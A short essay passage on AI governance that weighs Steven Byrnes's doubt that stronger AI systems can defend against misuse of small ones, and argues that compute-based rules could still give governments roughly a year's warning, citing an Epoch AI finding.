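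Byrnes accepts the usual reply that larger systems will still be stronger, but doubts that well-run organisations with big computers could therefore protect people from careless users of small ones. Whether an AI can help make a deadly virus depends on its own abilities, and a stronger AI elsewhere prevents this only if its owners use it for defence and defence is possible. I think he is right, but rules for large computers could still be useful. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the strongest models. The rules could give governments about that long to prepare for a new ability before it reached home computers, even if the minimum computation needed turned out to be far lower.
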